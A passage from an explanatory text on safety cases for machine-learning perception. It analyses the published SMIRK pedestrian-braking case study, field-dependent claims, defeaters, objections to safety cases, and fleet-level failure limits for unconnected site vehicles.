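### SMIRK's requirements and data

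One published safety case is detailed enough to check. In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), Borg, Henriksson and colleagues applied AMLAS to SMIRK, a pedestrian emergency braking system that runs in a driving simulator. They published the code, the images and the complete argument, and stressed that nobody should use SMIRK in a real vehicle.

The domain is very simple. A car travels at up to 70 km/h on a rural single-lane road in clear daylight, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who must be upright. When radar finds an object that the car would hit within four seconds, a neural network searches the camera image for a pedestrian. If it finds one, an input check compares that part of the image with the training data. The car brakes only if the input is similar enough to the training data and passes some simple rules, such as that a pedestrian must be on the ground.

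The check can therefore prevent braking for a real person. The developers explain this choice in their hazard analysis. If the system misses a pedestrian, that person could die, but the driver can still brake. Unnecessary braking can also be fatal, and the driver has no chance to counteract it.

The simulator supplied eight human figures and five basic shapes, such as cones and cubes. Each figure walked or ran through 616 scenarios with different speeds, directions and distances, which made 4,928 scenarios in all. Borg and colleagues kept the figures separate:

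| Data set | Human figures | Shapes |
|---|---|---|
| Development | Casual man, business casual woman, businessman | Cylinder |
| Internal test | Casual woman, business casual man | Sphere, cone |
| Verification | Businesswoman, child, construction worker | Cube, pyramid |

This separation makes verification a fair test of whether the network recognises new people. However, the 208,884 verification images show only three people, so they amount to far fewer independent trials.

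The network is YOLOv5s, a standard detector with about 7.5 million parameters. The developers trained it from scratch and chose its confidence threshold to limit false detections. Engineers from another organisation in the project then tested it.

### What SMIRK's tests found

The table gives the verification results for four of the performance requirements.

| Measure | Limit | Network alone | With input check |
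|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detections as a share of all images within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Misses as a share of all images within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per 1,000 images within 80 m | At most 1 | 2.1 | 0.15 |
| Runs of five images with two or more misses, within 80 m | At most 1% (requirement) or 3% (results table) | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The network alone produced too many false detections, and the input check solved this problem. The system did not meet the last requirement as worded, which was for 99% of runs to be good enough, because only 97.7% were. Borg and colleagues nevertheless conclude that it meets all its requirements. Their results table applies a looser limit, allowing 3% of runs to fall short.

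The input check also raised the number of misses within 80 m from 210 to 2,972. Of the 2,762 extra misses, 2,546 were images of the construction worker. The worker's miss rate rose from 0.08% to 3.8%, while the businesswoman's stayed near 0.1%. This is most likely because the check had learned what people look like from three figures in ordinary clothes, and work clothing looked too different. SMIRK also keeps treating an object as an anomaly once it has rejected it, so a worker whose first image fails the check stays rejected even if later images would pass.

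On a building site, almost everybody is a construction worker. SMIRK's weakness with construction workers does not show in the overall averages, and the developers' log of known errors does not include it. The log covers partly hidden pedestrians, distant children and the input check's poor performance at close range, which is why SMIRK does not use the check within 10 m.

In tests of the whole system, the car braked at the first opportunity in all 25 pedestrian scenarios and never braked in 13 scenarios with basic shapes. It still hit the pedestrian in two of the pedestrian scenarios. In one, the person started 20 m away and ran towards a car travelling at 16 m/s, and braking hardly reduced its speed. In the other, braking cut the speed from 11 m/s to about 3 m/s before the collision. In both cases SMIRK met its top requirement, which is to start braking when a collision is imminent.

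Borg and colleagues admit several limits. The simulated scenes contained only what they had added, so the network was exposed to very little variety in objects other than people. All pedestrians had the same radar signature, and all the basic shapes had another. The researchers had not systematically examined which parts of the argument would apply to a real car. Even for this minimal domain, AMLAS required 34 separate documents, data sets and other items, and the project took two years.

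BSI's use case for ISO/PAS 8800, by Hawkins, applies much the same reasoning to real photographs. It follows the stop-sign example, with about 52,000 German images of 43 types of sign. One requirement is that the data cover every viable combination of four levels each of rain, fog and glare, and three each of ambient light, obscuration and damage. There are 1,728 combinations, so one image of each sign type in each combination would take 74,304 images, more than the whole set, although some combinations may not be viable. The developers made up for a shortage of heavy-rain images with artificial ones. In the robustness test, the chosen model met its required score at haze levels up to 0.5.

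The BSI example is stronger on realistic images, and SMIRK shows what happens when the network controls the brakes. The BSI example ends with verification and has no section on operation. SMIRK's argument includes claims about operation, so it is more useful for working out what an unconnected product would need.

### Claims that depend on the field

SMIRK's argument has 33 numbered claims. Many concern finished work, such as whether the testers were independent of the developers, and a missing data connection does not affect them. Only use in the field could confirm the claims in the table below, and a later fix might be necessary if they were false. The table is written as if SMIRK were installed in real cars, and it keeps the argument's numbering.

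| Claim | What field data would show | Possible later fix |
|---|---|---|
| The data requirements are sufficient, and the data are relevant, complete and balanced (G3.2, G3.4, G3.5, G3.7) | Which people and conditions the cars meet | Collect data and retrain |
| The verification data and test platform represent real use (G5.5, G5.6) | Whether the miss rate on the road matches the tests | Repeat the tests, then retrain |
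| The requirements continue to hold in operation (G6.3, G6.6) | How the miss rate changes over the years | Retrain or withdraw |
| The design copes with the errors that developers predicted (G6.5) | Whether other errors occur | Change the design |
| The input check catches enough abnormal inputs (G6.7) | How often it rejects real people | Change the threshold |
| Leaving the braking to the driver is acceptable (G6.8) | Whether drivers still watch the road | Change the response |

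The claims above these in the diagram, including the top one, therefore have the same weakness. The argument also assumes that the hazard analysis allocated the right requirements to the network. Experience in use can show that this assumption is wrong too, as it did for the prostate cancer system.

SMIRK supports its claims about operation with the input check and the attentive driver, neither of which needs contact with the manufacturer. This is the right form of argument for an unconnected product, but the evidence is too weak. In single-image tests, the check rejected thousands of correct detections, mostly of the construction worker. The car braked for this figure in all four system tests that included it, but four tests are too few to show that such rejections are harmless.

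### A top claim for an unconnected fleet

SMIRK's top claim is that the pedestrian recognition component meets its safety requirements in the defined domain. The claim doesn't specify how long or for how many cars this holds. A manufacturer with connected cars can leave both unspecified because it can re-examine the claim every year, but the manufacturer of the site vehicles has to specify them before release.

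Its top claim might be: "Until the last vehicle expires, the fleet is expected to have no more than 200 dangerous failures, even if the manufacturer learns nothing and changes nothing after release." Five claims could support it:

1. At release, vehicles inside the domain have at most 0.36 dangerous failures per million hours.
2. Changes in work, clothing and cameras raise this rate no more than fourfold, and not before the sixth year.
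3. Work outside the domain adds no more than 20 failures, because the vehicle or its driver recognises the boundary and stops.
4. No vehicle starts after 20,000 running hours or ten years, whichever comes first.
5. These limits together keep the total within 200.

The fifth claim is simple arithmetic. The fleet runs for 10⁸ hours in each half of its life:

10⁸ × 0.36 × 10⁻⁶ + 10⁸ × 1.44 × 10⁻⁶ + 20 = 36 + 144 + 20 = 200

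The original criterion of one failure per million hours also allowed 200 failures, but only if the failure rate never changed. Allowing for change makes the requirement at release almost three times as strict. Under the zero-failure rule, the manufacturer would need about 8.3 million failure-free hours instead of 3 million, or about 830,000 staged encounters instead of 300,000.

The expiry condition is needed because total harm can't be limited without limiting use. If half the vehicles worked for another five years, they would add 5 × 10⁷ hours and 72 failures at the later rate. The limit on running hours covers customers who run double shifts, whose vehicles reach 20,000 hours in five years. The vehicle can enforce both limits with a protected clock and hour counter. It should do so by not starting, rather than by stopping halfway through a job, when it may be carrying a load.

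A total also shows what the manufacturer is asking others to accept. If one dangerous failure in ten causes a serious injury, as estimated earlier, 200 failures would cause about 20 serious injuries. A buyer, regulator or workers' representative can respond to that number more easily than to a rate per million hours.

The second claim is the hardest to support. The fourfold limit comes from one invented change in working posture, and no test before release can show what people will wear in the eighth year. The limit is at least explicit, so a reviewer can ask why it is four and not ten.

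### Defeaters

A *defeater* is a reason why a claim may be false or its support inadequate. The term comes from philosophy, where John Pollock used it for reasons that overturn a belief. Safety engineers usually distinguish three types, and SMIRK provides an example of each:

- A *rebutting* defeater contradicts the claim. SMIRK's developers claim that the system meets its requirements, but too many runs of five images contained two or more misses.
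- An *undermining* defeater attacks the evidence. Borg and colleagues report that their 25 pedestrian scenarios cover every pair of test conditions. Six appearances and five walking directions form 30 pairs, and each scenario can include only one of them, so at least five are missing. For example, the construction worker never walks straight towards the car.
- An *undercutting* defeater attacks the step from the evidence to the claim. Good results for three simulated figures may say little about real pedestrians.

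*Assurance 2.0: A Manifesto* (2020), by Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, proposes a more rigorous kind of safety case that gives a central role to defeaters, which are doubts about the argument. The team records these doubts as it builds the argument and investigates each one. It may find that a doubt is mistaken, change the design or the argument, or accept the doubt as a residual risk and explain why. The argument uses only a few types of step, such as splitting a claim into parts or replacing a general claim with a measurable one. For each step, the team must justify why the supporting claims are enough.

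Assurance 2.0 also asks how well evidence separates a claim from its alternatives. One measure compares the probability of the evidence if the claim is true with its probability if the claim is false:

log [P(evidence | claim) / P(evidence | not claim)]

Suppose the site vehicles complete 1,000 staged encounters without a miss. If the true miss rate is 1 in 100,000, as the manufacturer claims, the chance of this result is 99.0%. If it is 1.5 in 1,000, the chance is 22.3%. The result is about 4.4 times as likely at the claimed rate, so it is useful evidence against a detector that bad. At a miss rate of 2 in 100,000, however, the chance is 98.0% and the ratio is only 1.01, so the result is almost no evidence about whether the vehicles have twice the permitted miss rate.

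Bloomfield and Rushby's standard for a finished argument is *indefeasibility*, which means the team must be confident that it has dealt with every credible doubt and that no new information would change the decision. A manufacturer with connected products may fall short of this and still be able to limit the damage when a new defeater appears. The manufacturer of the site vehicles has far less room for error. If somebody introduces a reflective poncho in the third year, it is a real defeater even though nobody adds it to the safety case.

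### Objections to safety cases

Nancy Leveson, who developed STPA, argued in a 2011 paper on regulation by safety case that safety cases invite confirmation bias. People who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. Leveson prefers to ask how the system could be unsafe.

The Nimrod accident supports this objection. In 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the aircraft's safety case was full of errors and had missed serious dangers. The people involved had widely assumed that the Nimrod was safe anyway, because it had flown for decades.

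Defenders reply that a good safety case makes bias easier to find. Haddon-Cave recommended keeping such documents but making them shorter and more focused on risk, and Assurance 2.0 requires people to look for defeaters. SMIRK supports both sides. Its developers concluded that the system was safe even though their own tables contained the evidence about the construction worker, but anyone can find the problem because they published everything. Commercial manufacturers rarely do that, so the site vehicles' manufacturer would need reviewers who have full access and gain nothing from a favourable answer. The reviewers should finish before release, while the manufacturer can still change the network in response to a defeater.

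Another objection is that little evidence shows that safety cases prevent accidents. Most published studies show only that a team could write one. Paterson and colleagues accept that studies of AMLAS give some evidence that it can be applied, and they are still evaluating how effective it is. A controlled comparison would be difficult because serious accidents are rare and no company will build the same product twice to compare methods.

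Defenders of safety cases usually reply that the alternatives have no better evidence behind them. ISO 26262 recommends its software methods largely on expert judgement, and nobody has measured how many accidents each method prevents. This is a fair answer to somebody who wants to replace safety cases with a checklist, but it does not show that a safety case makes a product safer. A manufacturer should therefore not count the document itself as a safety measure. At most, it can lead somebody to install one, such as a lidar channel that can stop the vehicle.

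The third objection is to calculating a number for confidence in an argument. Suppose a safety case depends on 20 claims, and experts are 95% confident in each. Multiplying these figures, as if the claims were independent, gives 36% confidence in the whole. Using the figure for the weakest claim gives 95%. Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA reviewed proposed methods for such calculations in 2017. They showed that the methods can produce implausible results and found little evidence that any would be trustworthy in practice.

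Bloomfield and Rushby reply that reviewers should first decide whether each step is logically sound, then use probabilities to compare the strength of different parts and decide where more work is worthwhile. That is a sensible use of rough numbers. The limit of 200 failures is different because it follows from test results and exposure under stated assumptions. The manufacturer should not multiply it by an invented 95% confidence in those assumptions.

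### Assumptions that nobody will check

Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, describes safety as a contract. For every input i that satisfies the assumptions A, the output of the system M must satisfy the guarantee G:

A(i) ⇒ G(i, M(i))

The contract gives no guarantee for inputs that violate its assumptions. Burton notes that a further argument must show that the assumptions stay valid in operation, but leaves that argument to others. This argument is the most important part of the safety case for an unconnected product.

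Suppose the network misses 1 person in 100,000 when the assumptions hold, and they fail in 1% of encounters. In the worst case, the network misses everybody in that 1%. The overall miss rate could then be as high as:

0.99 × 0.00001 + 0.01 × 1 ≈ 0.01

This is about 1,000 times the limit, and nearly all of it comes from the false assumptions.

The manufacturer does not have to assume how common each group of people is if the network meets the limit separately for upright people, crouching people and people at night. The overall miss rate is an average of the rates for each condition, so it can never exceed the worst of them. Each condition needs its own test of about 300,000 encounters, and together the conditions have to cover everybody the vehicles will meet. The manufacturer must still assume something about how often people enter the path.

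The vehicle can enforce other assumptions itself, including those about speed, light and age. A site manager can check some of the rest, such as whether the fence is standing and whether workers wear the standard clothing, provided the manufacturer has told the manager that the safety case depends on these conditions.

Neither the vehicle nor anybody on site can check the remaining assumptions, such as that new clothing resembles the training photographs in the ways that matter to the network. The argument can rely on one of these only if the consequences of its being false are limited. The lidar channel described earlier misses 1 person in 1,000 whatever they are wearing, so adding it reduces the most that the 1% of encounters can contribute to the overall miss rate from 0.01 to 0.01 × 0.001, or 1 in 100,000. The overall miss rate is then at most about 2 in 100,000, which is twice the limit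 instead of 1,000 times the limit. A lidar that missed 1 person in 10,000 would reduce this maximum to about 1.1 in 100,000.

The lidar channel relies on assumptions about dust, slopes and people lying down, which are easier to check. If the manufacturer cannot find such a fallback, and the limit on total harm still depends on what people will wear in eight years, it should shorten the service life or keep some way to learn about the vehicles and withdraw them.
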